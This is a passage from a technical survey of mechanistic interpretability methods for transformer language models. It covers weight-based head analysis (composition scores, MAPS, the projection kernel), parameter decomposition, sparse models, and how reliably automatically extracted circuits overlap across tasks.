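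In a two-layer toy model, Elhage and colleagues found high K-composition scores between previous-token heads and induction heads. The scores were much less useful in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had already shown to interact in the indirect object circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. This confirms Nanda's earlier impression.

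The likely reason is dilution. Singular value decomposition splits a head's OV matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads one direction $v_i$ and writes one direction $u_i$ with strength $s_i$:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The head's squared composition score is the average of its pieces' squared scores, weighted by $s_i^2$. Suppose the strengths are equal and one piece scores five times as high as each of the other 63. The head then scores only about 17% higher than it would if that piece scored the same as the others, and the difference is hard to distinguish from noise.

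Merullo and colleagues therefore scored the pieces separately. One piece of an S-inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head when they paired it with a name mover in layer 9. The other three S-inhibition heads also had a dominant piece. To test the pieces causally, they measured how much more attention the name mover gave to the right name than to the wrong one. Removing the dominant piece from one head usually reduced this gap by 7 to 14%. Keeping only the dominant piece of each S-inhibition head left a gap of 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the full model. Keeping only the piece with the greatest strength $s_i$ left a gap of 0.04, so a head's strongest piece may have little to do with the task being studied.

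The method found no dominant piece linking a previous-token head to an induction head, so it missed the best-known motif. It recovered much of the indirect object circuit from the weights, but the search started from a known piece of a known head, and the team judged by eye how well the right heads stood out. It also found four heads that nobody had linked to the name mover. One of them attends to earlier words that could plausibly come next. Adding its output direction to the residual stream slightly increased the name mover's attention to those words on average, but the effect varied across examples.

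### MAPS: matching heads to known relations

A copying score tests for one function. Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), uses the same kind of vocabulary matrix to test for any function that a list of token pairs can express, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. They write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the factors:

$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

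The matrix $EW_{VO}U$ is the product of the embedding matrix $E$, the head's OV matrix $W_{VO}$ and the unembedding matrix $U$. Row $s$, written $\mathbf{m}_s$, holds a score for every token that the head might promote when it attends to token $s$. For most models, the embeddings first pass through the first MLP block, as in Gould and colleagues' work on successor heads.

For a relation $R$ with a list $\mathcal{D}_R$ of source and target tokens $(s,t)$, the relation score is the share of pairs whose target is among the $k$ highest entries in the source's row:

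$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in\mathcal{D}_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \text{top-}k(\mathbf{m}_s)\big]$$

Suppose the list has four countries, $k$ is 10, and a head produces these ranks:

| Source token | Target token | Rank of the target in the source's row | In the top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 | yes |
| Egypt | Cairo | 4 | yes |
| Chile | Santiago | 35 | no |
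| Bulgaria | Sofia | 212 | no |

The head's score is 50%. MAPS classifies a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. The actual list for GPT-2 has 43 countries, so a head qualifies with seven capitals in the top 10 (16.3%) but not with six (14.0%).

Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10 for GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi-2. They use 25 for Llama-3.1 because its vocabulary is more than twice as large and often has several tokens for one concept. They use 1 or 3 for copying. To find heads that suppress a target, they reverse the signs in the matrix and repeat the test.

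The 15% threshold separates trained heads from noise. A control test replaced the OV matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the real heads. However, a head that barely passes still fails on most of the list, so "implements" overstates what it does.

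### How well MAPS predicts behaviour

The evaluation covered 20 relations and six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B. One experiment compared the weight-based scores with the heads' outputs on text. The team gave the model sentences such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether a head's output at "England" promoted "London". They ran this test once with normal attention and once with the head forced to attend only to the final word.

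With forced attention, the correlation across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. It was highest for copying names and lowest, at 0.44, for matching an occupation to a workplace, which no head in this model does for more than 10% of the list. Most correlations changed little with normal attention, but the one for finding a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. In Pythia 12B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.89 to 0.60. A head may therefore act differently in a sentence than its OV matrix would on the word alone.

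In another experiment, Elhelo and Geva removed heads and measured accuracy on questions that require the relation, such as "The capital of France is". These are some of the results for Pythia 12B. The last column shows accuracy on tasks that need other relations, before and after removing the same heads.

| Relation | Unchanged model | Highest-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks |
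|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% → 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

This is good evidence that MAPS ranks the heads usefully. It is weaker evidence for the 15% threshold, because the team could also remove heads that scored well below it. Only 31 heads pass the threshold for capitals, but the team removed up to 150 (about a tenth of the model's heads) in order of score, stopping earlier if accuracy reached zero or no heads with a score above zero remained. In the Llama models the losses were often smaller, though for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in both comparisons.

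MAPS also identified the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small as heads that copy or suppress names. It found 25 other heads in the model with similar functions. Some of these may belong to circuits for other tasks. Others may copy names when they attend to them but rarely attend to them, and the OV matrix can't show how often they do.

The highest score for a relation is similar across models, which supports the idea that the same functions recur. The number of heads that share a function varies much more. For capitals, 60 heads pass in GPT-2 xl, 26 in Llama-3.1 70B and 5 in Llama-3.1 8B. Part of the variation comes from architecture. In the Llama models, groups of heads share their key and value weights, and the heads in a group often implement the same relation.

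### Describing a head without a list of relations

A list of relations can only find functions that somebody thought of. MAPS therefore has a second mode, which starts from the tokens that a head changes most. For a token with embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$, it calculates

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t W_{VO} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t \rVert}$$

Without the division, tokens with long embeddings would dominate. For each of the 30 tokens with the highest values, the program lists the five tokens that the head promotes most. GPT-4o then looks for a pattern in the list and can answer that there is none.

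Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For 62% of the heads, GPT-4o described a pattern among their 30 strongest tokens. The share was 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20 to 60% in the early and final ones. The patterns included completing words, capitalising them, and moving from one unit of time to the next larger one, such as "day" to "month". In a human study, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed. The 62% figure doesn't measure how much of each head's behaviour the description covers.

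MAPS ignores the QK matrix, so it can't show when a head will use its function. It would not distinguish an induction head from any other head that copies tokens. It also misses anything that token pairs can't express, such as idioms and positions. This probably explains its low coverage of early layers, where heads such as previous-token heads often write information for later heads to read instead of promoting words directly.

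MAPS can't put names that span several tokens in its matrix, but Elhelo and Geva tested whether scores from single-token names predict what heads do with longer ones. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation was about as high as for single-token names, or higher. The targets still had to be single tokens.

### Measuring overlap with the projection kernel

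Later work has returned to the connections between heads, which MAPS leaves out. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) argues that composition scores give too much weight to a head's strongest directions. Two heads can score high because a few strong directions line up, even if the rest don't.

Their alternative ignores strength. In GPT-2 small, the directions that a head can write to form a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The directions that a later head's queries can read form another, as do those for its keys and values. Let the columns of $B$ and $B'$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two of these subspaces. The projection kernel is

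$$\text{PK} = \lVert B^{\top} B' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The kernel is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular, 10 if they share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, and 64 if they are identical. Random subspaces of this size give about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

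In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the kernel picked out the connections from both of the top previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while the composition score clearly picked out only one. For GPT-2 small, the team ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head and checked how early the 36 of 144 heads with a known role appeared in the ranking. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads count as correct.

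| Where the earlier head's output enters | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

On average, the composition score barely beats chance on this test. The kernel does clearly better, though two general-purpose similarity measures beat it for values, with scores of 0.409 and 0.428. The kernel also outperforms the composition score in two other small models, by 0.268 to 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and by 0.251 to 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

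These figures measure how well the kernel finds heads with known roles, which is easier than finding the right connections. A high-ranking pair counts in the kernel's favour even if the two heads never interact. The 20 highest-scoring query connections include three from the known circuit, which link an S-inhibition head to a name mover and two backups. But even the top 30 connections of each type omit the links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of an S-inhibition head.

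The kernel can also compare two heads' queries, or their outputs, to find heads of the same type. On average across these comparisons, a pair of heads with the same role ranked above a pair with different roles about 81% of the time. But pairs with the same role are so rare that most high-ranking pairs would be false matches (the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.047).

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried to read a head's function from the words whose vectors lie closest to its output subspace. For one head in layer 10, these words were mostly about politics. But they found no clear functions when they looked at what heads promote on ordinary web text. Unlike MAPS, this approach uses only the output side of a head, so it can't show which input leads to which word.

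### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

All of these methods analyse one head or one pair of heads at a time. If several heads share a computation, or one head performs several, the head may be the wrong unit. Parameter decomposition looks for better units by splitting the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They approximate each weight matrix by a sum of parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

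$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

This looks like singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular and there can be more parts than the matrix has dimensions. Training chooses the parts by their effect on the model's output. For each token in a text, a second network estimates every part's causal importance $g_c$, from 0 if the model can do without the part to 1 if it needs the part in full. The method then runs the model with altered weights:

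$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to make as few parts as possible important for each token while keeping the output almost the same for every permitted choice of strengths. Training tests both random choices and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible. Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be too easy a test, because two parts might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both leaves it unchanged but removing either one changes it.

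The method needs a large amount of text and 400,000 training steps, so it loses a main advantage of working from weights. But its parts add up almost exactly to the original model's weights, so they describe that model rather than an imitation of it.

The decomposition produced about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for any one token. When the other parts were set to random strengths, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27% of its original training. Choosing those strengths adversarially did more damage, with the output changing moderately after 20 optimisation steps and bearing little resemblance to the original after 160. Some of the parts labelled unimportant must therefore still matter in certain combinations.

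### What the parts reveal about attention

The parts can cut across heads. Splitting the query and key weights also splits each head's QK matrix into interactions between pairs of parts:

$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c} \left( (u_{Q,c}^{h})^{\top} u_{K,c'}^{h} \right) v_{K,c'}^{\top}$$

The number in the large brackets is the strength of the interaction in head $h$. This model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so the strength also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

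In layer 1, a test on attention patterns finds one clear previous-token head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the token before. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token. In several heads, these two parts interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. A detector that scores heads would label one head and miss that its neighbours share its mechanism.

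The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation and line breaks, which makes several heads attend to the last boundary in the text. The previous-token head is one of them, so it uses the same query part to attend to both the previous token and the last boundary.

The team also traced how the model closes an angled bracket after "< u , v". Attention in layer 1 brings information about the opening bracket to the current position, where it helps trigger a layer 2 query for an opening bracket. This is Q-composition, in which an earlier layer's output enters a later layer's query. The paper doesn't report an induction circuit in this model, although earlier work had used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a toy transformer.

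### Whether the parts recur

Under adversarial testing, the model needed 150 parts to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown" and 160 to predict "his" in "The prince lost his crown". Of the original 150 parts, 95 appeared again at the same positions. These included the parts that detect the verb "lost" and help predict a pronoun. The parts that carry the information that a princess is female did not reappear.

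When the team required only that the selected parts predict "her" with the others switched off, six parts were enough. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when the team set the other parts to adversarial strengths, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer, but they leave out much of what the model does to reach it. A motif extracted from such a small graph could also be incomplete.

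Decompositions of the same model with different random seeds agreed only partially. For each part in one run, the team found the most similar part in another and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.52 for the directions that parts read, 0.48 for the directions they write, and 0.28 for whole parts, compared with 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 before training. The similarity is far above chance but too low for a catalogue of individual parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

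The number of active parts was more stable. It hardly changed when the team allowed half, twice or four times as many parts, so the method doesn't simply divide the model more finely when allowed more parts. A motif would also have to recur in separately trained models, and whether these parts do remains untested.

### Training models to be easier to read

Another option is to train a model to have simple circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections and makes the circuits compact enough to inspect directly. Parameter decomposition, by contrast, has to find simple parts in a model that wasn't designed to have them. The drawback of training a sparse model is that a motif in its weights may be a product of the constraint, and ordinary models may solve the same task differently.

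A related approach limits the activations instead of the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token. To measure how interpretable the neurons are, they had GPT-4o-mini describe what each one responds to, then use the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

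Circuits in this model are small. For a story about a hungry boy "looking for something to", 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the probability that the full model gave to "eat". Removing them from the full model left 20% of that probability, so other neurons can partly replace them. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons reached 95%, and the median was 12. The 95% tests switch off everything outside the circuit at once. The six parts for "her" passed this kind of test before failing the adversarial one.

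To compare these neurons with those of an ordinary model, Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP block to imitate the sparse one. They found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Even if an ordinary model contains the same circuit, a detector that examines its neurons one at a time would probably not recognise it.

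## Comparing circuits found for different tasks

Most of the detectors described so far require a description of the motif before the search starts. Researchers can avoid this by automatically extracting a circuit for each of several tasks and looking for the parts that the circuits share. Heads and connections that recur across tasks may form a motif that nobody has named yet. This approach works only if the extraction is reliable and tasks whose circuits share parts also share a mechanism, and recent results cast doubt on both assumptions.

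### Extracting a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit by patching paths and deciding by hand where to look next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges run from each component to every later one that can read its output. Starting at the output and working backwards, ACDC tries cutting each edge in turn by replacing the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. The cut becomes permanent if

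$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, and $H$ and $H_{\text{new}}$ are the remaining graph before and after the cut. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the remaining graph's predictions are from the full model's. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But ACDC's results depended on its settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted activations. In one experiment, the order in which it visited the edges also affected the result.

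ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, which is slow for large models. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

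This estimate can be badly wrong where the gradient is nearly flat. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over several points on a straight line between the two inputs. Their method is called EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\Big)$$

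The token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts are $s$ and $s'$, and five steps ($m=5$) usually suffice.

Relevance patching, which *RelP* (2025) introduced, changes the backward pass. As Li and Subramani (2026) describe it in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the method treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. Where an MLP block multiplies two signals, each gets half the credit. With these rules, the method needs only one backward pass.

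To see how the methods differ, suppose a component outputs $z = 3$ on the clean prompt and $z = 0$ on the corrupted one, and its effect on the answer is $\min(z, 1)$.

| Method | Slope it uses | Estimated effect of patching in the corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | none, since it measures the effect | −1 |
| Plain gradient at the clean prompt | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 0.2 | −0.6 |
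| RelP | 1/3 | −1 |

The plain gradient misses the component completely. EAP-IG approaches the right answer as the number of steps grows. RelP is exact here only because the corrupted value is zero. *RelP* reports that, on indirect object prompts in eight models, the method's scores were closer than plain gradient scores to activation patching scores, especially for MLP blocks.

A circuit made of edges that score well individually may still fail at the task. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still does the task when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted values. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those found with plain gradients, and often more so. Both methods found most of the components in reference circuits, so comparing lists of components would not have revealed the difference in faithfulness.

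Methods that rank edges one at a time can select edges that do not connect to each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits for a copying task kept 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, which ranks edges individually, kept 2 to 15%.

### Measuring how much two circuits share

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts that appear in either circuit:

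$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one task's circuit contains heads a, b, c and d, and another's contains b, c, d, e and f. They share three of the six distinct heads, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. The same overlap is 75% of the first circuit and 60% of the second, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

Differences in size also lower the index. If one circuit lies entirely inside another that is twice as large, the index is only 0.5. For comparison, two random selections that each contain a tenth of a model's parts would have an index of about 0.05.

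### Shared parts as shared mechanisms

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) make the best-known case for reuse in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the indirect object task with a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small did poorly on the coloured objects task, so they used GPT-2 medium and first had to reproduce the indirect object circuit there.

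In GPT-2 medium, the indirect object and coloured-objects circuits found by path patching share 25 heads. Another four heads appear only in the indirect object circuit and three only in the coloured-objects circuit, so the overlap (Jaccard index) is 25/32, or 78%. The model has 384 heads, and two random sets of these sizes would share about two.

Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to steer heads that copy a word to the output, helping them avoid the repeated name in one task and find the right colour in the other. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads steer the copying heads by attending from the end of the prompt to the object in the question and the word "color". When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those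 layers had no effect.

The overlap is more convincing because the heads had known roles in both tasks and the team tested a prediction. The heads that steer the copying heads away from wrong answers were also active on coloured objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the team adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for indirect objects, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the indirect object circuit. These results showed that the shared heads still worked together in the new task, which a list of shared heads could not establish.

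Circuits for other pairs of tasks overlap much less. Merullo and colleagues note that, in GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing a range of years shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes two later studies that found circuit parts shared between tasks. Lan and colleagues found shared subcircuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 small and Llama-2 7B, and these partly transferred between tasks. Mondorf and colleagues studied string-editing operations and found that some parts are shared between operations and others are specific to one. According to Li and Subramani, the circuits for simple operations can also be combined to represent more complex ones. If that holds more widely, researchers could use a catalogue of motifs to describe new tasks as combinations of known parts.

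### Consistency and specificity

None of this rules out the simpler explanation that the shared parts are needed for every task. Li and Subramani tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, answering a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

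For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part of the model with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. A task's circuit $S$ contains the parts that appear in at least half of its prompt circuits. They then measured three things. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

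Necessity compares removing the task circuit with removing a random set of parts of the same number and kind:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random parts} - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the unchanged model}}$$

The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, then

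$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of its sums right, 60% after random parts are removed, and 10% after the addition circuit is removed. Necessity is (60 − 10)/80, or about 0.63. If removing another task's circuit leaves accuracy at 15% on average, accuracy drops by 65 points instead of 70, so the specificity gap is 5 points. Removing the addition circuit therefore hurts addition much more than removing random parts, but only slightly more than removing another task's circuit.

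| Units and method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task. Removing a circuit made of neurons damages its own task far more than other tasks, but these circuits are inconsistent across prompts and cover only a small part of what the model uses on any one prompt. The conclusions were the same whether the removed parts were set to zero or replaced with averages.

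In Gemma-2-2B, features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. On the indirect object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. If so, a search for recurring features would miss the ones that pick out the name.

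The component results partly reflect how few MLP blocks a model has. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG strongly favours the blocks. The model's addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks. Any two circuits that each consist of 24 of these 26 blocks must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, regardless of task. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical.

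This also limits what the ablations can show. Ablating nearly all of a model's MLP blocks will probably make it fail at every task, so a specificity gap near zero is almost inevitable. No properly matched random set exists either, because only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more heads, and their specificity gaps were also small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points with EAP-IG. These results support the finding, while the Gemma results add little.

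The critique applies less directly to the 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads and let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs, so shared MLP blocks could not raise the figure. But their evidence covers only one model and one pair of tasks, which they chose because the two tasks seemed likely to need similar steps.

### Two methods, one task

Changing the extraction method can alter a component circuit more than changing the task. Li and Subramani found an average Jaccard index of 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, compared with 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

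EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks and more parts from early layers, while RelP selects more from late ones. These differences hold across tasks, so circuits from one method look alike even when the tasks differ. Neuron circuits, however, overlapped more between methods on the same task, with an index of 0.16, than between tasks. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for the two halves of ARC.

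Comparisons between tasks therefore have to use the same method throughout, and a shared part is a better candidate for a motif if a second method also finds it. *RelP*'s closer match to activation patching is not enough to show which circuit is right. In the table above, removing RelP's component circuits did only slightly more damage than removing random parts, whereas removing EAP-IG's did much more.

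### What all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 of the 700 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani looked at where the heads attend from the last token of each prompt, using 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Where it attends | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% of its attention goes to the first token | An attention sink |
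| Layer 9, head 21 | Divided between the first token and the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions | Partly a sink, partly reading labels |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 74% goes to the body of the prompt, often to the digits in a sum, the names in a sentence or the true and false values in a logical expression | Fetching the material the task is about |

The third head is the most interesting candidate for a motif. It attends to different content in each task, but usually to what the model needs for the answer. A detector with a fixed target, such as the token after an earlier copy of the current token, would probably miss it. However, the evidence so far is only about attention, and the induction and name-mover results showed that a head can attend to the right place without causing the answer.

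Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable reading of their results. Low specificity counts against a circuit only if every task should have a separate one. Training may favour reusable motifs, such as retrieving an item from the prompt or binding an object to its colour, and the shared core may consist of these. If so, the core is worth studying for its own sake, and its reuse could help explain how models handle new tasks.

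For most tasks, removing the parts that two circuits shared did more harm than removing the parts that belonged to only one. This would happen if the shared core contained useful motifs, but also if it contained blocks that merely keep the residual stream in a usable state, so the ablations do not favour the first explanation over the second. Addition was the exception. The parts found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on sums and an average of 25% on the other tasks, so the model seems to have some components specific to arithmetic.

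Comparing circuits by MLP block is too coarse to show whether two tasks use the same neurons. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found would appear only as one shared MLP block. Two tasks that used entirely different neurons in that block would also appear to share it.

### One task, many circuits

Low overlap between circuits can also mislead, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed with circuits for common and rare words. Each prompt contained a sequence of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and the model had to supply the target. There were five conditions, one for each of four bands of word frequency and one that mixed all four. ACDC ran on three separate samples of prompts for each Pythia model and condition.

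| Model | Overlap between two samples from one condition | Overlap between conditions | Edges found in all five conditions | Accuracy using only those edges, relative to the full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 74% | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 51% | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 36% | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 39% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 27% | 14% |

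Drawing new prompts of the same kind changed the circuit almost as much as switching to rarer or more common words, so most of the difference between conditions is not due to word frequency.

The edges found in all five conditions were not enough on their own, especially in the larger models. But in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit. Edges found in only one condition were useless by themselves, and just 1 to 2% of them appeared in all three samples. Adding these edges to the five-condition core helped the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as the condition they came from.

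Redundancy probably explains this. If either of two routes can carry the same information, ACDC can cut whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Slight differences between samples can determine which route ACDC keeps.

As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different parts, circuits for the same rule overlapped by an average of 0.79 across samples, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. Parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The researchers repeated the main comparison on a grammar task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and again found different circuits that mostly worked on one another's inputs.

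These results cover only the Pythia family. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, and it could have missed specialisation at particular positions or among features inside a component.

Motif counts from a single extracted circuit are unreliable. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of edges recurred in all three samples from the same condition. A wiring pattern with three edges recurs only if all three edges do, so many of the patterns counted in one run would be missing from the next. A single circuit can also undercount motifs. If a model contains two parallel copies of a motif, a method that prunes as much as it can may leave only one.

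*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends extracting a circuit at least three times, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of the extractions. With ACDC this takes a lot of GPU time, about 736 hours for the 75 circuits. Keeping only the edges that appear every time would be too strict, given the 14% in the last row of the table.

### When overlap supports a motif

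The number of mechanisms a researcher finds can also depend on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun scored every edge in Gemma-2-2B by how much its removal mattered, rather than keeping or dropping it, then compared the edge rankings between subtasks. With a required correlation of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, and close to 1 each subtask formed its own.

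The families at 0.6 matched differences in behaviour. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different family from sums with the longer number second, and swapping the operands sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This suggests that the model treats the two orders differently. Showing that it uses different mechanisms would still require testing whether each family's circuit works on the other family's sums.

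Interpreting the overlap between two tasks' circuits requires two baselines. Repeated extractions for one task show how high overlap can go, and circuits for unrelated tasks show how much any two tasks share. If circuits from two samples of task A overlap by 0.6, those for tasks A and B by 0.55, and those for task A and several unrelated tasks by about 0.2, A and B are good candidates for a shared mechanism. If the unrelated tasks also reach 0.5, the overlap between A and B is weak evidence of one. The studies here each provide part of this evidence. Li and Subramani compared unrelated tasks, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its extractions.

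The unrelated tasks should also have the same answer format, since tasks can share circuit parts just because they require the same kind of answer. Using RelP, Li and Subramani found high overlap between the circuits for the colour questions and ARC, which are both multiple choice. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison of two yes-or-no tasks, where the shared heads might weigh evidence the same way in both tasks or only produce the answer.

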